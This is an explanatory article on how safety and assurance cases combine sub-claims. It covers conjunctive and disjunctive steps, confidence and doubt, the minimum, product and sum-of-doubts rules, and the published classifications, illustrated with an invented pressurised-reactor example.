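# Combining sub-claims in safety cases: when all must hold, when one is enough, and how confidence is carried upward

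## Safety cases, sub-claims and confidence

A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Companies prepare safety cases for nuclear plants, railways, aircraft, medical devices, oil and gas installations and military equipment. A safety case is one kind of assurance case, and an assurance case can also concern security or availability. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), written by the Assurance Case Working Group of the UK's Safety-Critical Systems Club, defines an assurance case as a "reasoned and compelling argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system will operate as intended. Much of the literature uses the term "assurance case" even when the subject is safety, and the logic is the same for both.

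In older methods of assurance, engineers investigated accidents and wrote rules to prevent a repeat, as Rushby recounts in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (2015). Later guidelines listed what developers had to achieve. DO-178C, which covers software on commercial aeroplanes, describes 71 objectives for the most critical software but gives no explicit reason why meeting them makes the software safe enough. A safety case has to give that reason. Developers gain some freedom to choose their methods, but somebody has to judge whether their reasoning holds.

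The developers of a system usually write its safety case. According to *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), developers must build a safe system and give true and compelling reasons for believing it safe, while assessors check that they have done so. Assessors review the argument without reconstructing it, though they may commission their own analyses. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) includes certification bodies, auditors and regulators among the assessors, and also counts operators and affected members of the public among the case's audience. The decisions that depend on a case include whether to deploy or change the system, whether to collect more evidence and when to retire the system. The case should therefore be kept up to date for as long as the system is in use.

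### Claims, steps and evidence

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the relief valve opens at its set pressure". The top claim in a safety case is usually too broad for any single test or analysis to settle, so narrower claims support it, and still narrower claims support those. Each step in this structure is a single inference from sub-claims to the parent claim they support. A claim can be a sub-claim in one step and the parent claim in the step below.

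The bottom level of a safety case is evidence, such as test results, analyses, inspections and operating records. Authors may also leave a claim unsupported and mark it as an assumption.

In Bloomfield and Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, evidence enters the argument in two steps. The writer of the safety case first states what was measured, and then what the measurement means for safety. Mistakes tend to happen in the second step. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this with a false conclusion drawn from sound measurements of American bombers in the Second World War. Returning aircraft had more bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage than in the engines, which seemed to show that the fuselage needed armour. But planes with heavily damaged engines had not returned, so they were missing from the sample. The statistician Abraham Wald therefore advised armouring the engines instead.

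A step can also depend on a side-claim, which is a condition that must hold for the inference to be sound. Suppose someone argues that a plant is safe because it controls each hazard on a list. Even if every sub-claim about a listed hazard is true, the plant could still be dangerous if the list omits a hazard. The argument therefore needs the side-claim that the list is complete. Another common side-claim is that two safety devices are independent.

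Logically, a side-claim works like another sub-claim, since the step needs it to be true. But Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, keep it separate because such conditions are often the main source of remaining doubt, and assessors scrutinise them better when they are stated explicitly. A side-claim can have its own supporting argument. For the hazard list, that argument might cite a well-accepted method of hazard analysis and show that the analysts applied it diligently.

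### The two main notations

Authors often draw the argument as a diagram. One notation for this is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. In GSN, a claim is called a "goal" and appears in a rectangle, while a reference to an item of evidence is called a "solution" and appears in a circle. A parallelogram holds a "strategy", a short description of how the sub-claims support the parent claim. Ovals hold assumptions and justifications. Lines with solid arrowheads run from each goal to whatever supports it, and lines with hollow arrowheads attach the context in which a claim or strategy applies. A goal may support several parents, but no chain of support may lead back to its start.

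Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) comes from Adelard, a British safety consultancy. Its diagrams use different shapes from GSN's, and its arrows run the other way, from the support up to the claim. Rushby finds a larger difference in emphasis, because CAE authors explain at length, in the text attached to an argument node, why the step is justified, whereas a GSN diagram is meant to convey the main argument through its structure. Assurance 2.0 builds on CAE, and its steps regularly include side-claims. In GSN, a side-claim would typically appear as an assumption attached to a strategy, or as another goal.

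Writing an argument in either notation does not make it true. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group says that GSN only documents what an author asserts, so that readers can see and challenge it. The group's example shows a primary and a secondary protection system built to different safety integrity levels, which are grades of required rigour. The group suggests that a reader could reasonably ask whether those levels suit the hazards.

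### Steps that need everything, and steps that need one thing

In a conjunctive step, the parent claim follows only if every sub-claim is true. For example, "The house is locked up for the night" follows from three sub-claims: the front door is locked, the back door is locked, and the ground-floor windows are locked. If even one of those windows is open, the parent claim is false.

In a disjunctive step, the parent claim follows if any one sub-claim is true. For example, "Ana can get into her flat tonight" follows if she has her key or if her flatmate is home to open the door.

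Engineering arguments use both conjunctive and disjunctive steps. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, associate conjunctive steps with "divide and conquer", which splits a complex claim into parts that must all hold. Their example of a disjunctive step is a hazard with two alternative mitigation measures, each able to deal with it alone.

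### Confidence and doubt

Assessors are rarely certain of a claim. Bloomfield and Rushby define confidence in a claim as a subjective probability, meaning the assessor's own estimate, between 0 and 1, of how likely the claim is to be true. Doubt is one minus confidence, so an assessor with confidence 0.90 has doubt 0.10. If the assessor divides the total probability among all the ways the system and its surroundings might be, given what the assessor already knows, confidence is the combined share of the possibilities in which the claim is true.

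Assessors cannot measure a confidence figure directly. Test results and service history should influence it, but two competent assessors may still reach different figures from the same evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that assessors use an orderly method to reach consensus where possible.

A single probability also doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. An assessor may give a claim a probability of 0.5 after seeing strong evidence on both sides, or after seeing no evidence at all. Herd and colleagues use Subjective Logic, which splits an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, the three adding up to one. Uncertainty is low in the first case and equal to one in the second.

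Many organisations prefer ordered grades such as low, medium and high, which are quick to elicit and don't imply false precision. Grades give only an order, so "high" is above "medium" by an unspecified amount. An assessor can pick out the lowest or highest grade in a set, which is one reason people who work with grades find rules based on the minimum and maximum natural. Multiplying or adding grades is meaningless until someone assigns them numbers. In their 2024 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby use 0.9 for "confident" and 0.99 for "very confident" as inputs for weighing evidence. Their earlier manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), suggests 95% for high confidence and 5% for low, values deliberately exaggerated so that what-if exercises show which parts of an argument matter most.

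Expressing confidence in words also carries a risk, because people interpret the same words differently. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the planning of the Bay of Pigs invasion, where officials read the phrase "fair chance" in different ways and the confusion contributed to the failure. They contrast this with the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, where engineers had serious qualitative worries about seals in cold weather, but managers relied on numerical risk estimates that understated the uncertainty.

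Confidence in a claim is different from a failure rate, though both are probabilities and the claim itself often contains a failure rate. Suppose an assessor has confidence of 0.85 in the claim "the relief valve fails to open on fewer than one demand in a thousand". The assessor then thinks there is an 85% chance that the valve's failure rate is below one in a thousand. Further testing can raise the 0.85 without altering the valve. Loosening the claim to one failure in a hundred demands cannot lower confidence, because any valve that meets the stricter limit also meets the looser one. A confidence figure therefore means little without the exact wording of the claim.

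The two quantities can be used together. Regulators want catastrophic failures on commercial aircraft to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that testing alone cannot show this, because without other information it would take around a billion hours of failure-free testing, or some 115,000 years. If all we know about a system is that it has run for a number of hours without failure, the chance that it will run as long again without failing is only about one half. After the same test, an assessor who began with 95% confidence that the system contains no critical faults may expect roughly ten times as many further hours without a critical failure. That starting confidence has to come from the argument about how the developers designed and checked the system.

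Researchers disagree about how far to trust such numbers. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined twelve published methods for calculating confidence in assurance arguments. They altered the methods' own worked examples and found that every method could give implausible results. Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that the methods combined two tasks, judging whether an argument is sound and judging how strongly it supports its conclusion. They settle soundness first, through logic and deliberate challenge, and only then calculate confidence. Even so, they attach little significance to the absolute values and use the calculations mainly to compare arguments, or parts of one argument. This seems the right amount of trust. Although a calculated 0.87 is a poor reason to start up a plant, it can be worth asking why a rival argument for the same plant comes out at 0.70.

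### A reactor as the running example

The operator of a pressurised reactor vessel might claim that it is acceptably safe, using an argument with two steps. In the upper step, the vessel is safe because the plant controls over-pressure and isolates leaks, provided that the list of hazards is complete. In the lower step, the plant controls over-pressure because it has two devices, either of which would be enough alone. An electronic trip shuts off the heat when sensors detect high pressure, and a mechanical relief valve opens and vents the vessel.

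The lower step includes the side-claim that the two devices are independent, meaning that if one fails, the other is no more likely to fail. A single working device controls the pressure whether or not the two are independent, but independence affects how much the second device should add to an assessor's confidence.

All the numbers below are invented. They describe no real plant, and their only purpose is to make the reasoning concrete.

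| Claim | Place in the argument | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The reactor is acceptably safe | Top claim | Open |
| The plant controls over-pressure | Sub-claim of the top claim | Open |
| The plant isolates leaks | Sub-claim of the top claim | 0.92 |
| The hazard list is complete | Side-claim of the upper step | 0.90 |
| The electronic trip controls over-pressure | Sub-claim of the over-pressure claim | 0.90 |
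| The relief valve controls over-pressure | Sub-claim of the over-pressure claim | 0.85 |
| The trip and the valve are independent | Side-claim of the lower step | 0.95 |

An assessor has to fill the two open cells, working upwards from the over-pressure claim to the top claim. The cells need different rules, because the trip can still prevent over-pressure if the relief valve fails, but an undetected leak makes the reactor unsafe however well the plant controls its pressure.

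These two situations can look alike in a core GSN diagram, since both can be drawn as lines from a parent goal to the goals beneath it. Herd and colleagues point out that the notation relies on expert judgement to decide whether support is conjunctive or disjunctive, and how to combine several supports that may depend on each other. How much confidence should a parent claim receive from the figures beneath it, and what must an assessor know about the step to work that out?

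## Deciding whether a step needs all of its sub-claims or only one

An assessor can classify a step by testing whether the parent claim still follows when a sub-claim is false. The assessor first supposes that every sub-claim and side-claim is true. If the parent claim doesn't follow even then, the step is faulty and there is nothing to classify. Otherwise, the assessor supposes that each sub-claim in turn is false, keeping everything else true, and checks whether the parent claim still follows. If it never does, the step is conjunctive. If there are two sub-claims and the parent claim still follows whichever one is false, the step is disjunctive.

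Steps with three or more sub-claims need a further check. Suppose a controller reads three pressure sensors and shuts off the heat when at least two of them register high pressure. The controller still works if any one sensor fails, but one working sensor is not enough. To catch cases like this, the assessor also checks whether the parent claim would follow if only one sub-claim were true. The step is disjunctive only if this holds for every sub-claim.

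The test is whether the parent claim still follows when a sub-claim is false, not whether it is still true. In *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) mark each claim as true, false or unsupported. When a step needs all of its sub-claims and one is false, they mark the parent claim as unsupported. Marking it false would be denying the antecedent, the fallacy of inferring "if not A, then not B" from "if A, then B". A reactor with an incomplete hazard list may still be safe, because the missing hazard may never arise, but the argument is no longer a reason to believe that it is.

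Sometimes the test turns up a sub-claim that is neither needed for the parent claim nor enough to establish it alone. In *On the Interpretation Of Assurance Case Arguments*, Rushby (2015) describes "confidence claims" that strengthen an argument if they are true but don't invalidate it if they are false. "A second team checked the leak calculations" might be one. It gives an assessor more reason to believe the claim about leaks and belongs underneath that claim.

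### The test on the reactor

The reactor argument has two steps, and each has a side-claim, so there are six suppositions to make.

| Claim supposed false | Parent claim | Does the parent claim still follow? |
|---|---|---|
| The plant controls over-pressure | The reactor is acceptably safe | No, because the vessel could burst |
| The plant isolates leaks | The reactor is acceptably safe | No, because the contents could escape |
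| The hazard list is complete | The reactor is acceptably safe | No, because an unlisted hazard could cause an accident |
| The electronic trip controls over-pressure | The plant controls over-pressure | Yes, because the relief valve vents the vessel |
| The relief valve controls over-pressure | The plant controls over-pressure | Yes, because the trip shuts off the heat |
| The trip and the valve are independent | The plant controls over-pressure | Yes, because both devices still work |

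The upper step is conjunctive, so both sub-claims must hold and the hazard list must be complete. The lower step is disjunctive, so one of its sub-claims is enough.

Independence, in the last row, is an unusual side-claim because it affects only confidence in the conclusion, not whether the conclusion follows. In Assurance 2.0, a disjunctive step makes its parent claim true only if the side-claim and at least one sub-claim are true. If the operator enters independence as an ordinary side-claim and it turns out to be false, the over-pressure claim becomes unsupported even though both devices work, which is stricter than the logic requires.

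### Common kinds of step

When a step divides a claim by hazard, as the upper step of the reactor argument does, all of its sub-claims must hold. This is because one uncontrolled hazard is enough to cause an accident, however well the plant controls the others.

A division by component is usually conjunctive too. In an example from Bloomfield and colleagues, an electrician wants assurance that a newly installed light works, and argues that the bulb, the switch and the wiring are all sound. The light needs all three. If the fitting held two bulbs and either gave enough light, only one bulb would have to work, but the switch and wiring would still be needed. An assessor therefore has to know whether one component can substitute for another. The parent claim also needs exact wording, because the bulb, switch and wiring may work today and fail next month. The three sub-claims support "the light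 works now" but not "the light will go on working for a year".

A step that splits a claim by operating mode, such as start-up, normal running and shutdown, is also conjunctive, because the plant will pass through all of the modes. If the vessel is unsafe during start-up, the parent claim fails even if the vessel is safe at full power. The argument can omit a mode only if the operator never uses it, and the parent claim must then state that restriction. The side-claim is that the list includes every mode and the transitions between them.

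In a sequence, every stage is necessary because each depends on the one before. For the electronic trip to work, a sensor must detect high pressure, a controller must send a signal and a breaker must cut the power to the heater. The wording of a sub-claim can make the test difficult to apply. An assessor cannot suppose that the sensor fails while "The breaker opens when pressure is high" stays true, because that claim depends on the sensor and controller working. Rewording it as "The breaker opens when it receives a signal" avoids the problem because the claim then covers only the breaker.

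Alternative mitigations form a disjunctive step only if each can deal with the whole hazard. For example, a vessel with two relief valves needs only one of them if each can vent all the steam the heater produces, but it needs both if each can vent only half.

The same caution applies when several legs support one claim. In *Assessing the Overall Sufficiency of Safety Arguments*, Ayoub, Chang and colleagues (2013) imagine a system with ten safety requirements and two legs, one from testing and one from formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a design meets a requirement. If engineers verify and test all ten requirements, each requirement keeps some support when either leg fails. If they verify requirements one to three and test four to ten, losing either leg leaves some requirements with no support, so the step is conjunctive. Even with full coverage, the step is disjunctive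 only if each leg would be convincing by itself, which assessors often doubt.

An assumption behind one leg can change whether a step needs both legs or only one. Ayoub and colleagues describe a claim that some hardware has no systematic flaws, supported by clean test results and by the use of an established design. Both legs seem to cover the whole claim. But the test leg depends on the assumption that testing reveals all wiring and configuration mistakes, and an expert might think that it reveals only 80% of the possible flaws. In that case the test leg no longer covers the whole claim, and the established design has to support the rest alone.

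### Redundant devices in Assurance 2.0

Assurance 2.0 uses a "decomposition block" to divide a parent claim into sub-claims. These blocks are normally conjunctive, and Bloomfield and colleagues argue that they should be so even for redundant devices. They consider a system with two subsystems, A and B, either of which is enough for safety. With a disjunctive block, the developers could argue only about A, but nobody knows in advance which subsystem will be working when the system needs one. The developers also wouldn't have to examine whether A and B interfere with each other when both are working. In the reactor, for instance, an open relief valve might lower the pressure so quickly that the trip's sensors never register a high reading, and the heater would stay on while the vessel boiled dry.

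Bloomfield and colleagues therefore use three sub-claims, all necessary, covering the cases where both subsystems work, where only A works and where only B works. They word each sub-claim as a statement of which subsystems are working, so taken literally the three cannot all be true. The sub-claims make sense when read as claims about what happens in each case, much like operating modes. For the reactor, the developers would have to show that the vessel stays within its pressure limit when both devices act, when only the trip acts and when only the valve acts. They would also have to show that at least one device acts whenever the pressure rises too far. That last claim is a disjunction, so the argument still contains an "or" within one of its claims.

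The choice between the two forms depends on what the sub-claims mean. If "the electronic trip controls over-pressure" means that the trip will work every time, and the operator can establish this, the valve is logically unnecessary. Operators install a second device because they cannot establish this with enough confidence, and a strict reliability target can make both devices necessary. Developers who use the three-case form must also look for interference between the devices, which is a good reason to prefer it for real plants. The simpler disjunctive form is still correct for the reactor example, provided the two devices don't obstruct each other.

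Bloomfield and colleagues reject disjunctive blocks for rival arguments as well. Developers may offer two arguments so that assessors who dislike one can consider the other, but a disjunctive block would count as complete with only one of them. Rushby had earlier taken a similar position, conjoining the sub-claims in every reasoning step and treating disjunctions as a sign that the step is really about weighing evidence.

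Bloomfield and colleagues allow one exception in positive arguments, for templates that cover several possible systems. In such a template, a bulb might count as having a long life if it is an LED or if its label gives a life of 10,000 hours. The developers then complete whichever branch fits the bulb they used.

Disjunctive blocks are more useful in negative arguments, which set out reasons why a claim might be false so that the developers can refute them. Negation swaps the two kinds of step, by a rule of logic known as De Morgan's law:

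- "Not (P and Q)" is equivalent to "not P or not Q".
- "Not (P or Q)" is equivalent to "not P and not Q".

The plant fails to control over-pressure only if both the trip and the valve fail, so the negative version of the lower step is conjunctive. In the upper step, failure to control either hazard makes the reactor unsafe, so the negative version is disjunctive. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that this reversal is valid only when the sub-claims are necessary for the parent claim as well as sufficient. Otherwise, the reversal is again the fallacy of denying the antecedent.

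Their negative example is confusing because "A is not working safely" is enough to make the redundant system unsafe, even though B alone was supposed to be sufficient for safety. The example works only if the sub-claim means that the system is unsafe when A works alone.

A software tool could switch automatically to disjunction in the negative parts of an argument. Bloomfield and colleagues prefer a separate disjunctive block, because developers then have to choose disjunction deliberately and assessors can see that choice.

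### Mixed steps

Suppose the operator had left out the over-pressure claim and drawn the trip, the valve and the leak claim directly beneath "the reactor is acceptably safe". The parent claim would survive the loss of the trip or of the valve, but not the loss of the leak claim. The step is neither purely conjunctive nor purely disjunctive, and an assessor who applied one rule to all three sub-claims would get a wrong answer. The correct structure is

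(trip **or** valve) **and** leaks isolated **and** hazard list complete.

Restoring the over-pressure claim separates the "or" from the "and", so each of the two steps uses only one of them. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche, 2015) does the same for a claim that has two alternative supports and also depends on a statement of context. It adds an intermediate node for the two alternatives, then combines that node with the context.

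The method works for more complicated steps. The assessor lists every smallest group of sub-claims that is enough for the parent claim, joins the members of each group with "and", and joins the groups with "or". For the three sensors, this gives

(1 **and** 2) **or** (1 **and** 3) **or** (2 **and** 3).

Any step can be written this way as long as making another sub-claim true never undermines the parent claim. If two devices might interfere with each other, the developers need a further claim that the devices don't interfere.

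### The published classifications

Researchers who calculate confidence have sorted steps into types because each type has its own formula. In *Support for Argument Structures Review and Assessment*, Cyra and Górski (2011) sort them by what happens to the conclusion if a single premise is false, which is similar to the test above.

In two of Cyra and Górski's argument types, one false premise is enough to defeat the argument. Their examples come from PIPS, a system that gives its users personalised health services. In the first example, the information from a patient's device is reliable if both the device and the transmission channel are reliable. If either fails, Cyra and Górski treat the information as unreliable. They call this a "necessary and sufficient condition list", or NSC-argument. The second example infers that the information is reliable from the device's conformity with the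 European Medical Devices Directive. A device that doesn't conform might still be accurate, so non-conformity doesn't settle whether the information is reliable. They call this a "sufficient condition list", or SC-argument. Both types are conjunctive steps, and they differ only in the effect of a false premise, which makes the conclusion false in an NSC-argument and unsupported in an SC-argument.

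In the other types of argument, one false premise weakens support for the conclusion but does not remove it. A "complementary" or C-argument has premises that each cover part of the conclusion. For example, an ophthalmologist, a laryngologist and a dentist might each report that a patient is well. An "alternative" or A-argument has independent lines of support for the whole conclusion. When premises partly overlap, Cyra and Górski treat the argument as complementary if the overlap is small and as alternative if it is large.

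Ayoub and colleagues keep the alternative type, rename the complementary type "disjoint", and add two types for partial coverage. In "overlap", each support covers some ground that the other doesn't. In "containment", one support covers everything the other covers and more. They also mention an "arbitrary" type for three or more supports in which some share ground but no part is common to all. They leave out NSC- and SC-arguments because they argue that each premise in a safety case should contribute something, and that none should be so important that its failure defeats the whole argument. If there were such a premise, a reviewer could check it without calculation.

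A weighted average doesn't fit arguments about hazards. In one of their examples, the argument deals with only two of three identified hazards, and the calculation keeps two-thirds of the support for the claim that all of them are under control. By the test above, that claim has no support left. Ayoub and colleagues suggest that a reviewer can reject a case with an obviously missing mitigation, but that doesn't help when a mitigation is merely doubtful. The doubt must still lower confidence in the parent claim, and a weighted average dilutes its effect.

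Guiochet and colleagues use two types of argument. Their alternative arguments resemble Cyra and Górski's. Their complementary arguments require all the sub-claims together, but each sub-claim has a weight. At full weight, confidence in the parent claim drops to zero when confidence in any sub-claim does, as in a conjunctive step. At lower weights, some confidence remains, so the label "complementary" also covers steps that can tolerate the loss of a sub-claim.

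| What happens when one sub-claim is false | Cyra and Górski | Ayoub and colleagues | Guiochet and colleagues | Bloomfield and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The parent claim is false | NSC-argument | Left out | Complementary, full weights | Conjunctive block, parent marked unsupported |
| The parent claim no longer follows | SC-argument | Left out | Complementary, full weights | Conjunctive block |
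| Part of the parent claim loses its support | C-argument | Disjoint | Complementary, lower weights | Conjunctive block, no partial credit |
| The parent claim keeps partial or full support from overlapping sub-claims | C- or A-argument, depending on the overlap | Overlap or containment | Left out | No separate type |
| The parent claim still follows from another sub-claim | A-argument | Alternative | Alternative | Disjunctive block, mainly for templates and negative arguments |
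| The answer depends on which sub-claim is false | Combination of types | Combination of types | Intermediate node | Nested blocks |

The match is approximate, because three of these classifications describe how support rises and falls, while Bloomfield and colleagues' blocks concern whether a conclusion follows. The main disagreement is in the third row. Partial credit makes some sense for "This patient is healthy", which can be roughly right even if one examination goes badly, but not for "The reactor is acceptably safe" when a leak could kill someone. For safety claims, an assessor should treat a complementary step as conjunctive unless the parent claim allows for exceptions.

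Analysts have little help in choosing a type. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, point out that the methods lack strict guidelines for choosing a formula, and that such guidelines may be impossible to write. They constructed examples in which Cyra and Górski's method and Ayoub and colleagues' method hid missing or contrary evidence. They found no counterexample to Guiochet and colleagues' method, but it had no worked example that they could reproduce and vary.

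Cyra and Górski tested their method on 31 master's students, split into three groups. The students' judgements typically differed from the calculated results by 0.66 to 1.10 categories on a verbal scale, about as much as from the students' own earlier answers. But the researchers used the same data to calibrate the formulas and to assess them. Each group also worked on only one kind of step, so the results give little idea of whether people can tell the kinds apart.

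Informal logic, the study of everyday argument, has a similar distinction between linked and convergent reasons. Linked reasons support a conclusion only when combined. For example, "the shop closes at six" and "it is now seven" together show that the shop is closed. Convergent reasons each support a conclusion separately, as a low price and a good location might for renting a flat. Linked reasons correspond closely to conjunctive steps, but convergent reasons are a broader group than disjunctive steps, because each may add some weight without being enough alone. An assessor who finds two convergent reasons for a safety claim therefore still has to check whether either is sufficient by itself.

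### Arrows that look the same

A plain arrow shows none of these distinctions. Guiochet and colleagues describe both alternative and complementary arguments with the words "A supported by B and C". For the two relief valves discussed earlier, a GSN diagram could show "the valves prevent over-pressure" with an arrow to a goal for each valve. The diagram would look the same whether each valve could vent all the steam or only half. If each could vent only half, a reader who assumed full-size valves would wrongly think the vessel safe with one valve out of service.

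Neither of GSN's two kinds of link shows whether a goal needs all of its supports. GSN does have a symbol for choice, a solid diamond with an optional label such as "1 of 3". The standard's working group, ACWG, lists it among the changes in version 3 and explains that readers had confused choice with optional elements in earlier versions. But the diamond is part of GSN's patterns, which are reusable templates, and shows how many of the branches an author should develop for a particular system. If a finished argument contains both valves, the reader has to learn from the text whether one is enough.

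## Combining sub-claims that must all hold: minimum, product and sum of doubts

For a conjunctive step, an assessor needs the probability that all the sub-claims and side-claims are true together. The separate confidence figures limit this probability to a range but don't determine its exact value, which also depends on whether the claims would be false in the same circumstances. The ends of the range are called the Fréchet bounds.

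### The Fréchet bounds

In the reactor argument, the assessor has confidence 0.92 that the plant isolates leaks and 0.90 that the hazard list is complete. Both claims can be true only if the hazard list is complete, which has probability 0.90, so confidence in the pair cannot exceed 0.90. A conjunction of any number of claims is never more probable than its least probable member, so the minimum of the individual confidences is the upper bound.

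To find the lower bound, the assessor adds the doubts, 0.08 and 0.10. The probability that at least one claim is false is at most 0.18, so confidence in the pair is at least 0.82. If both claims could be false at once, the probability is less than 0.18, because the sum counts that case twice.

For n claims with confidences c₁ to cₙ, the same reasoning gives

max(0, c₁ + … + cₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ confidence in the conjunction ≤ min(c₁, …, cₙ).

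The left-hand side is the sum of doubts rule, which gives one minus the sum of the doubts, or zero if they add up to more than one.

The minimum is exactly right only when the stronger claims are true whenever the weakest one is. In the reactor, this would mean the plant fails to isolate a leak only if the hazard list is also incomplete, perhaps because the one leak it cannot isolate is one the analysts forgot to list. The sum of doubts is exactly right when no two claims can be false together. If the claims are independent, the correct answer is the product, 0.92 × 0.90 = 0.828.

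The minimum is therefore the most optimistic estimate that the probabilities allow for the chance that everything in the step is true. It probably seems cautious because it is the lowest of the assessor's starting figures and no average of them can be lower.

The sum of doubts needs no assumption about how the claims are related, but the product assumes they are independent. The product is too low if the claims tend to be true together, and too high if they tend to be false at different times. The latter could happen if one inspector had time to check either the leak isolation or the hazard list properly, but not both. With two claims, the product exceeds the lower bound given by the sum of doubts by only the product of the two doubts, here 0.008, so the choice between the methods hardly matters when doubts are small and few.

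The reactor's top claim also needs the over-pressure claim, whose confidence, x, is not yet determined. For the top claim, the sum of doubts gives x − 0.18, the product gives 0.828x, and the minimum gives the lower of x and 0.90. With the electronic trip alone, x would be 0.90, so the minimum would already be at its limit of 0.90. Adding a relief valve would raise the product from 0.745 towards 0.828 but could not raise the minimum, however much the valve improved the plant.

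These bounds apply to the conjunction. The parent claim may be more probable, because it can be true even when the argument for it fails. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example in which software has passed its tests. The argument depends on the test oracle, which decides whether each test result is correct. Under their invented probabilities, the oracle has about a 94% chance of being correct before testing. They then use a Bayesian network, a graph of how uncertain quantities depend on each other, and find a 99.49% probability that the software is correct once it has passed. Most of that confidence comes from their assumption, made before the tests, that the developers would probably write correct software. The conjunction can supply no more confidence than the minimum, so an assessor who reports more needs a reason from outside the step.

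### Twenty sub-claims at 0.95

The three rules give similar results for two strong sub-claims, but their results differ widely when there are many. The table shows the results when every sub-claim has confidence 0.95.

| Number of sub-claims | Minimum | Product | Sum of doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.36 | 0 |

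If confidence in each of twenty sub-claims is 0.95, confidence that they all hold can be anywhere from 0 to 0.95. Suppose each sub-claim states that a particular valve works, and a technician checked all twenty valves with the same gauge. There is a 5% chance that the gauge was faulty and all the valves are bad, and otherwise they all work. Confidence that every valve works is then 0.95. Suppose instead that exactly one valve is known to be defective, but not which one. Confidence in each valve is still 0.95, but confidence that they all work is 0.

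An assessor who reports 0.95 in the second case has made a serious mistake, and no one could detect it from the twenty figures alone. It is also hard to notice in a real safety case, where the twenty sub-claims may be spread over several pages and levels of the argument.

### Why the minimum remains attractive

The minimum can be applied directly to ordered grades, so the minimum of twenty-five "highs" is "high". Multiplying grades requires a convention for what the product is. The *Assurance 2.0* manifesto suggests that the product of 15 to 25 "highs" is "medium". If "high" means 0.95, the product of fifteen is 0.46 and the product of twenty-five is 0.28, so the convention is reasonable, but someone still has to choose and defend it.

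The minimum also doesn't fall as an argument gets deeper. Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend the product and the sum of doubts for reasoning steps in general. They now advise against this because both rules give very low confidence in the top claim, sometimes zero, and their results depend little on how the argument is arranged. The minimum avoids such low results, but its stability doesn't make it accurate. As Graydon and Holloway point out, a technique that always reported "medium" would be perfectly repeatable without measuring confidence.

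Worse, a writer can raise the minimum by splitting the weakest claim. Suppose the weakest sub-claim is "both pumps work", with confidence 0.90, and every other sub-claim is at 0.95 or above. The writer replaces the pump claim with one claim for each pump. If the doubt of 0.10 divides evenly between them, each new claim has confidence 0.95, and the minimum rises from 0.90 to 0.95 without any new evidence about the pumps. The sum of the doubts is unchanged, because the two doubts of 0.05 add up to 0.10.

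The third attraction of the minimum is that it identifies the weakest sub-claim, which is often the best place to look for more evidence. This is useful even to an assessor who doesn't accept the minimum as the confidence in the parent claim. But the weakest sub-claim isn't always the best target. If nineteen sub-claims each have doubt 0.05 and one has doubt 0.06, removing all doubt about the weakest reduces the total only from 1.01 to 0.95. A shared improvement, such as a better gauge for checking every valve, would reduce the total much more.

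### Where the minimum is exact

The minimum is the correct rule in some systems of reasoning, such as possibility theory, which Lotfi Zadeh introduced in 1978 and Didier Dubois and Henri Prade developed. The theory gives each possible state of the world a grade of plausibility from 0 to 1, with at least one state at 1. The possibility of a claim is the grade of the most plausible state in which the claim is true. The claim's necessity is one minus the possibility that it is false.

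To find the necessity of "A and B", an assessor looks for the most plausible state in which A or B is false. This is either the most plausible state in which A is false or the most plausible state in which B is false, whichever has the higher grade. If the grades are 0.05 and 0.10, the possibility that the conjunction is false is 0.10, so its necessity is 0.90, the lower of the two separate necessities, 0.95 and 0.90. Taking the minimum is exact for any number of claims and does not require independence. It needs only an order of grades and a way to reverse it, so words can replace the numbers.

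Necessity differs from probability. A necessity of 0.95 means that the most plausible state in which the claim is false has a plausibility of 0.05. The necessity is the same whether there is one such state or twenty, because it depends only on the most plausible failure. That may suit an assessor who wants to know how far-fetched that failure is, but a regulator who wants to know how often such arguments turn out to be wrong needs a measure that adds the failures up, as probability does. Possibility theory justifies taking the minimum only if the inputs were grades of necessity in the first place, so an assessor who estimated probabilities cannot cite it in support.

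Three-valued logic also uses the minimum. Its values, from lowest to highest, are "false", "uncertain" and "true". A conjunction is true if all its members are true, false if any member is false, and uncertain otherwise, so it always has the lowest value among its members.

Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025) build a method on this in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*. They object to numerical confidence because a number doesn't show how much knowledge went into it. An assessor marks a claim at the bottom of the argument as true or false only if the knowledge behind it passes four tests. The evidence must be plentiful and consistent, its interpretation must be uncontroversial, its source must be trustworthy and its methods must be sound. If the knowledge fails a test, the assessor may still treat the claim as an assumption if somebody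 can enforce it or detect when it stops being true. Otherwise the claim is uncertain.

Hafver and colleagues don't apply the minimum to side-claims. If the side-claim is true, the parent claim takes the value of the combined sub-claims. If the side-claim is false or uncertain, the parent claim is uncertain. For example, if all the listed hazards are under control but the list is incomplete, the minimum would make "the reactor is acceptably safe" false, whereas their rule makes it uncertain. This avoids the fallacy of denying the antecedent. The rule doesn't avoid this fallacy for sub-claims, because a false sub-claim can still make its parent claim false.

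They illustrate the method with a machine-learning tool that looks for cracks in photographs. The top claim is that the tool detects cracks as well as an expert who inspects the structure at close range. They suppose there is strong knowledge that the tool matches experts on a set of test images, and that these images resemble the ones it will be used on. But experts might find more cracks in person than they do in photographs. This doubt is unresolved, so the top claim is uncertain however good the test results are.

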